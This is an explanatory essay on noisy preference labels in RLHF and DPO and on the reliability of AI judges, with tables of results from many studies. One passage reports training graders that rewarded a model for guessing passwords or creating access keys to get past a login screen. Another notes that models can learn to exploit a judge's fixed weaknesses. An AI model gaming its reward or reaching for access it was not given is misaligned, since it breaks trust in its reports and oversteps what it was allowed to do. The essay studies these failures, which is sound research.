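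Chowdhury and colleagues tested their corrected loss in 2024 by flipping 40% of the labels in the data used to train a small language model to write positive film reviews. A separate classifier scored the reviews. The corrected loss reached 0.99 out of 1, the same as training on clean labels, while plain DPO scored 0.88 and smoothing 0.83. The test suited the method because the flips were uniform, the researchers knew the flip rate, and they had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

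### Accuracy survives many flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predictions moved towards 50%, as the flip model implies. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model had been overconfident.

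The percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's accuracy started at 70%, keeping 95% of it would leave 66.5%, but keeping 79% would leave about 55%. The 79% came from a seven-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF). Shen and colleagues suspect that this dataset was noisier to begin with.

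The datasets may also have contained more labels than training required. Flipping another 30% of labels should raise the number of labels needed about sixfold, but on a general test of reward models, training on 10,000 examples often worked as well as training on the full dataset.

Accuracy can also fail to show damage that appears later. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used labels showing which of two comparisons had the stronger preference. Randomly flipping half of these labels, which removed all their information, made one version of the method slightly more accurate on its test set, but its language model won fewer head-to-head comparisons.

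Disputed items are not necessarily noise. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation data. One had the items with the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the original spread of agreement, and one was random. The reward model trained on the matched spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on low-agreement items was clearly the worst.

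The models also learned different things. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and expert ratings of news summaries.

| Training items | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Original spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

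The test items were a random sample, which favours a training set with a similar mix, so the advantage in accuracy may not carry over to other tests. But the result is still evidence against discarding every contested item. One pair in the data split 22 raters 11 to 11. It would be a mistake to treat half of those votes as flipped labels, because together they are good evidence that the score gap is close to zero.

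### Reward models that vote on the labels

If some labels are worse than others, a developer might try to find them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher despite having been trained on the opposite label. In one example, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

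To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% of those with a gap near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps did worse than chance, and reversing those labels fixed this.

The published version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), also turns the average gap into a soft label. A pair with a gap of 2 gets a target of 88%, and one with a gap of −2 gets 12%, which partly reverses the original label. With GPT-4 as the judge, language models trained with variants of these methods won 22% to 69% of harmlessness comparisons against the standard method and lost 6% to 10%. On helpfulness, they won 20% to 28% and lost 16% to 21%.

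The ten models all learned from the same labels, so their judgments are not independent. If most raters favour long answers, all ten models will too, and they will flag the rater who correctly chose a short one. GPT-4's judgments might match theirs if it has the same preference. The example about studying for a test is probably a mistake, but the method cannot distinguish it from a case in which the lone rater was right.

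Estimates of how many labels are wrong also vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, while the ten models rejected 25%. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers is consistent with a worker error rate between about 25% and 37%, assuming the researchers were at least as accurate as the workers. The 2026 paper also flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer and 47.8% of a dataset built from Reddit. If 47.8% of labels were flipped at random, compensating would take about 500 times as many labels, so I would be wary of reading that figure as an error rate.

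### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

Later methods try to correct individual labels during training. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proved that under plain DPO, smoothing and the corrected loss, a label keeps influencing training however low a probability the model gives it. The paper's alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's influence by a power of that probability, so a label with a 1% probability has almost no effect. The method can also estimate the share of wrong labels without any known answers, but only by assuming that the model can represent the true preferences exactly and that flipped labels are extremely unlikely under them. The second assumption fails for mistakes on close pairs, because either label is fairly likely there.

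*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) weights each preference pair as clean, flipped or tied, according to how well each state fits the model's current scores. Training then reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages a large score gap, in proportion to those weights. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. In the paper's main experiment, which added no flipped labels, label smoothing lost to plain DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons.

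In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each label a weight from 1 to 0, where 1 means the label is trusted, ½ means it is ignored and 0 means it is reversed. The weight stays at exactly 1 unless the model clearly disagrees with the label. They compared this method, RW-DPO, with four others on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model judged the results against plain DPO trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means equally good.

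| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The corrected loss helped but did not restore the original quality, even though Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. Smoothing was worse than doing nothing. The noise hardly affected the two newer methods.

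PLC-DPO and RW-DPO mostly failed to find the flipped labels. The share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs was 10%, 20% and 30% at the three flip rates, the same as if it had been spread at random. RW-DPO did better, with 26% to 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, but it flagged only about 30% of the flips. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no flips had been added. Much of their benefit may therefore come from making training less confident in general, although UltraFeedback's original labels also contain some errors. Those labels came from an AI model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how human raters err.

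Having only one label per pair limits how well any method can find flips. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true score gap and assumed a 50% chance of a flip would misjudge 27% of labels at a gap of 1 and 12% at a gap of 2. Flips are usually rarer than that, so marking a label as flipped is more likely to be a mistake. At a flip rate of 16%, a label that contradicts a true gap of 1 is a flip only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the rater held the minority view on a close comparison.

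### Error rates for raters and spreads for responses

The flip model can also have a separate error rate for each rater. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, combines the Bradley-Terry model with one reliability weight per person. A label from a rater who errs 5% of the time is worth about five from a rater who errs 30% of the time, because (1−2ε)² is 0.81 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Raters don't strictly have to judge the same items, as they do in the Dawid-Skene method, because a reward model can connect their answers on similar items. This approach needs a record of who gave each label, which many public datasets lack. Like Dawid-Skene, it penalises raters whose values are unusual but stable.

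A distributional reward model drops the idea that each response has one score. It predicts an average μ and a spread s for each response. If the scores follow a bell curve and vary independently,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the ratio into a probability. A response that some people love and others hate can then have the same average as a bland one but a wider spread. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, such models were somewhat better than standard ones at recognising pairs that divide raters.

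However, a model cannot infer the spread from a single pair. An average gap of 0.5 with a combined spread of 1 predicts a 69% preference for A, and so does a gap of 2 with a spread of 4. The model needs other pairs or richer labels to distinguish the two cases. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) recommends graded labels such as "slightly better", which make a model less confident about subtle differences. They also allow a rater to be wrong by one step instead of completely.

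Even a good estimate of how much answers vary does not show why they vary. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. But they argue that models of random choice cannot distinguish such a preference from answers with no preference behind them, or from answers that depend on the wording or the order of the responses.

### When the flip rate depends on the item

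A single flip rate can make matters worse if some items are harder than others. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that raters are certain on 46% of items and toss a coin on the rest. They agree 73% of the time, so a developer might set ε to 16%. Given a recorded share q for response A, the corrected loss aims for a true share of

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For the coin-toss items, where the labels are noisy, the corrected probability is 50%, so the correction changes nothing. For the easy items, where the labels are clean and q is 100%, the corrected probability is 124%. No model can predict a probability above 100%, so training keeps widening the score gap indefinitely. If 60% of raters prefer the worse response because they share a mistake, the formula raises 60% to 65% and trains the model to prefer the worse response more strongly.

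A richer model could learn which items are more likely to be mislabelled. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Human Preferences Flip* with FA-DPO, which uses features such as response length to predict the probability that each pair's label was flipped. They simulated flips that depended on each pair's content, then measured how often a small language model scored the right response higher on clean UltraFeedback data.

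| Flipped labels | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

When 40% of the labels were flipped, the corrected loss did worse than chance, while FA-DPO's performance barely dropped. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller but still large, with FA-DPO at 78.9% and the corrected loss at 64.0%.

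Richer noise models can therefore capture some of the structure in label errors, but this test favoured FA-DPO. Xu and colleagues generated the flips from the same kinds of features that FA-DPO was built to use, although they gave it only length. They also reversed every label whose simulated flip probability passed 80%, which made the flips deterministic, whereas real raters tend to split over a confusing pair. The proof that FA-DPO learns the right flip probabilities assumes that the model already matches the true preferences, which is the goal of training.

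### Errors that lean one way

FA-DPO's features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so it can learn that raters make more mistakes on long texts, but not that those mistakes favour the longer text. Suppose raters wrongly choose the longer response 40% of the time when it is worse, and never wrongly choose the shorter one. If the longer response is better half the time, FA-DPO would estimate a flip rate of about 20% for all these pairs and discount correct labels as much as wrong ones.

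One could add a feature for which response is longer, but then the labels cannot settle what it means. Let r be the true score, ℓ the length of a response and b the strength of the raters' bias. The probability that a rater picks A is

$$\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)+b\,[\ell(A)-\ell(B)]\big) = \sigma\big(r'(A)-r'(B)\big), \qquad r'(x)=r(x)+b\,\ell(x)$$

The left side describes raters who are biased towards length, and the right side describes unbiased raters who think longer answers are better. Both predict the same labels for every pair, even with random flips added to both, so collecting more labels can't show which description is true. A developer who uses a flip model has to assume one or the other. The same algebra applies to flattery, a confident tone or any other quality that raters reward by mistake.

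In a simulation, Luo and colleagues flipped preference labels according to a feature unrelated to the true preferences, then measured the angle between the preferences each method learned and the true ones. The error was 0.591 for plain DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, the best correction method, compared with 0.153 for training on correct labels. RW-DPO closed only about 6% of the gap, even though the researchers had tuned every method on correctly labelled data. It did much better when the flipped pairs were obvious ones, where 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

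Evidence from outside the labels can help show whether raters prefer longer responses for their length or their quality. A developer could lengthen a response without improving it and see whether raters like it more, or measure how often raters err on questions with known answers. With about 200 such questions of each type, the developer could estimate an error rate of 16% to within five percentage points. Measuring length bias would require separate estimates for cases where the longer answer is better and cases where it is worse.

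This matters for debate because Irving and colleagues expect a model trained on human verdicts to judge most debates. If people's mistakes are random, the developer can compensate by collecting two to four times as many verdicts. But if people tend to side with the more confident debater, the model will learn to do the same, and the debaters will learn to sound confident.

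## AI judges in place of human raters

Replacing human raters with an AI judge can remove some inconsistency. The judge does not get tired, can make fewer slips of attention, and can apply the same written rubric to every output. But a developer who uses only one judge will see no disagreement between raters, and so will no longer find out that the three psychiatrists hold different standards for mental health advice. The judge's consistent mistakes would also stay in the data, where a model in training can learn to exploit them.

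### Graders in use in 2026

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) divides training tasks by how easily a computer can check the result. Fixed rules or test cases can grade those that are easy to check. For the rest, developers have traditionally used a reward model trained on many human comparisons. DeepSeek instead has the language model it is training grade outputs using rubrics, so the same network learns to produce answers and to judge them at the same time. People supply only a "minimal set" of annotations. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but its account of the method includes no figures on how often they match human judgements.

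In this design, the judge grades its own outputs. It also changes as training proceeds, so it doesn't provide the fixed standard that is supposed to be an advantage of AI judges.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a mixture of human and automated judges. Crowd workers still choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the grader may be a language model or a fixed program. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, screens training episodes for cheating, and other models ran about 4,100 investigations of the behaviour of each of the two new models.

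Anthropic also describes graders that rewarded the wrong thing. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and the reward favoured attempts in which the model guessed common passwords or created new access keys. Staff discovered this by reading transcripts. A later audit found that about half of the environments for training computer use encouraged such shortcuts or left room for them, and Anthropic temporarily removed these from future training. Rerunning the graders would probably not have exposed the problem, because a fixed program gives the same reward each time.

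### People agree less than models do

In the *TaP* study, Jin and colleagues had three students and six AI models label the same 300 pairs of Chinese answers. The students agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of the pairs, while any two models agreed on 90% to 96%.

Part of this gap comes from the procedure. Each student gave one verdict per pair and could call a tie. Each model scored both responses on four qualities, then scored them again with their order reversed, and Jin and colleagues averaged the scores. Averaging removes some random error and makes ties rare.

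The students' labels also provide a rough test of whether the models shared mistakes. If all errors are independent and there are two possible answers, agreement within each group predicts agreement between the groups:

$$(2A_{HM}-1)^2 = (2A_{HH}-1)(2A_{MM}-1)$$

On average, students agreed with each other on 78.4% of pairs and models agreed with each other on 92.7%. If their mistakes were all independent, a student and a model should agree on about 84.8% of pairs. They agreed on 82.9%, so there is little sign that the models shared mistakes the students didn't make, although ties make the calculation approximate. This test would not detect wrong answers that both the students and the models favoured, for instance because they were longer.

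A study of maths tutoring had a different result. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies why a student had got a question wrong. The possible labels included a conceptual gap, a slip in the working and "not applicable", for cases with too little information. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 cases, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' answers. For kappa, the formula simplifies to the square root of the product of the two within-group figures, which is about 0.67 here. The models' actual kappa with the researchers' agreed labels was lower, at 0.52 to 0.60.

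Whatever the right label was, the models' most common error was to diagnose a conceptual gap. All three did so even when the recording cut out in the middle of a student's calculation. The researchers chose "not applicable" for 21 cases, while each model chose it for 9 or 10. Neither a majority vote of the three models nor a newer Google model with the maximum amount of reasoning matched the researchers better than the best of the three did alone.

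In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate the relevance of 280 papers from one to three stars. In the reported comparison, the two people agreed only modestly with each other, but more than either agreed with the model.

| Source | Measure | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Agreement rate | 77% to 80% | 74% to 90% | 90% to 96% |
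| Cohn and colleagues | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.52 to 0.60, against the people's agreed labels | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Kappa | 0.31 | −0.01 and 0.17 | Not reported |

The models' ratings in the literature review also varied less than the two people's, with standard deviations of 0.55 and 0.63 stars against 0.76 and 0.69. Lower variation does not necessarily make a judge more reliable, since one that gave every paper two stars would have no variation but be useless. Only six papers appeared in both the people's top 31 and Claude's, while two random selections would share three or four. The people had discussed their criteria with each other, however, and ChatGPT had proposed some of the papers it rated, which may help explain why its ratings varied least.

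### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for magistrates, four AI judges ranked models in almost the same order (0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). The paper presents this as a sign that the judges responded to real differences in quality. They probably did to some extent, but a shared bias toward long, formal answers could also produce such close agreement.

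AI judges are likely to share tastes and mistakes because developers train on overlapping collections of public text, and Anthropic's training data also include text generated by other models. Judges may also favour their own work. In Jin and colleagues' dataset, GPT-4 wrote one of the five responses to each prompt, so its own answer appeared in four of the ten pairs it compared.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one multiple-choice leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong option, which would raise agreement among people too. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies, so using better models may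 not make the errors of a panel of AI judges more independent.

Shared errors distort scores when one model's answers are the answer key for another's. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions. A weaker model is right on 70%, all of which the judge also gets right, and a stronger model is right on 90%, including everything the judge gets right. When the judge and the model being scored are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The weaker model would then score 82% and the stronger one 86%, so the 20-point gap between them would shrink to 4 points.

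| | True accuracy | Both right | Same wrong answer | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 70% | 70% | 12% | 82% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 80% | 6% | 86% |

A true gap of 20 points shrinks to four. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where judges overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones. Underrating matters more for scalable oversight, where the judge is by definition the weaker system.

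Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items with 100 human answers each. The majority of the human answers counted as correct. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

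The correlation between the judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on the other three datasets the best single judge beat the panel. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the three most similar pairs were all made up of models from different companies.

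On 1,000 response comparisons that had definite right answers, the panel was still worth only 1.99 votes, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the result, as it might if the models had sided with a reasonable minority of people on unclear items. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes. That is probably too high, because the calculation treats the majority's answer as right and so cannot detect a mistake that most people made.

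*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the errors that Jev, a different kind of automated judge, made confidently. It listed several possible causes, including reading the rubric too literally, shared training and reluctance to award top marks, but could not separate them.

### Verdicts that still change

AI judges are not perfectly consistent either. All nine of Kohli's judges showed some preference for whichever response came first, although their instructions warned against this. Jin and colleagues swapped the order of responses to account for this bias, and order strongly affected one small model that judged debates.

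Telling a judge where an answer came from can also affect the score. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 score transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and varied only whether they were attributed to Claude or to another company's model. Scores were about 0.1 points out of 10 higher with Claude's name. This bias is small, but the test would not detect a preference for Claude's style that doesn't depend on the name.

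Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the models' answers left Kohli's panel between 71.8% and 72.9% accurate. Individual verdicts may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Having the judges reason step by step lowered accuracy to 69.2% and made their errors more alike.

Most of this inconsistency is easier to handle than inconsistency in people. A developer can run a judge ten times on every item, in both orders and with several wordings, and measure how often the verdict changes. Running both orders cancels a general preference for the first response. A steady bias is easier to measure and correct than one that shifts from rater to rater. For example, a tutoring company that knew its judge overused "conceptual gap" could have a person review those cases.

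Models can also learn to target a judge's fixed standard. If the judge has a predictable weakness, training will tend to reward outputs that exploit it. Early in reinforcement learning, Claude Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though the task instructions did not. Anthropic does not think this led to gaming in most cases.

### Checking the judge against people

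Researchers usually validate an AI judge by comparing it with human raters. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 responses for violations of a rubric. They agreed with the AI judge 86.7% of the time. Their kappa with the judge was 0.71, within 0.05 of their kappa with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared AI judges with the combined labels of five experts. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.84 across three measures, and on each measure it was within the range for pairs of experts. These are good results for tasks with specific criteria.

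However, the tutoring models would have passed the same test. Their kappa with the researchers' agreed labels was about the same as the researchers' initial kappa with each other, although all three models tended towards the same wrong diagnosis. If people are right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, an AI judge with the same accuracy will agree with them as often as they agree with each other, even if its mistakes are systematic. But a vote of five people would correct most of their errors, while running the judge five times would correct none if it makes the same mistakes each time.

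A better test is to check the direction of the judges' errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared the verdicts of four AI judges with those of clinicians on whether each of 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. In total, the judges were too lenient 54 times and too strict 11 times. Combining the judges did not make the verdicts more valid. A developer who checked only whether the judges agreed with each other would have overestimated how safe the medical AI was.

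An AI judge validated against human raters on one quality may still disagree with them on another. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the intraclass correlation between people's and AI judges' ratings of individual responses was 0.51 for guardedness but only 0.12 for deference. The low agreement on deference is worrying because excessive deference to users is close to flattery, which human raters are thought to reward by mistake.

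Human labels are an imperfect reference too. If a person labels 84% of items correctly, a perfect judge would agree with that person on only 84% of items, and would score lower than a judge that copied the person's mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument about unstable preferences to any setting that treats human judgements as ground truth, including model evaluation.

AI judges may reduce the need for human labels less than developers hope. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of reliable labels needed by more than half. Developers may have no reliable labels at all for questions that people cannot judge unaided.

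Where people can judge, sending them only the items on which AI judges disagree can miss mistakes that all the judges share. In Kohli's main experiment, people would have reviewed 681 of the 1,000 items and seen about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. The other 29 were among the 319 items on which all nine judges agreed. A random sample of 100 unanimous verdicts would have contained about nine mistakes, enough to show the developer that unanimous verdicts could be wrong.
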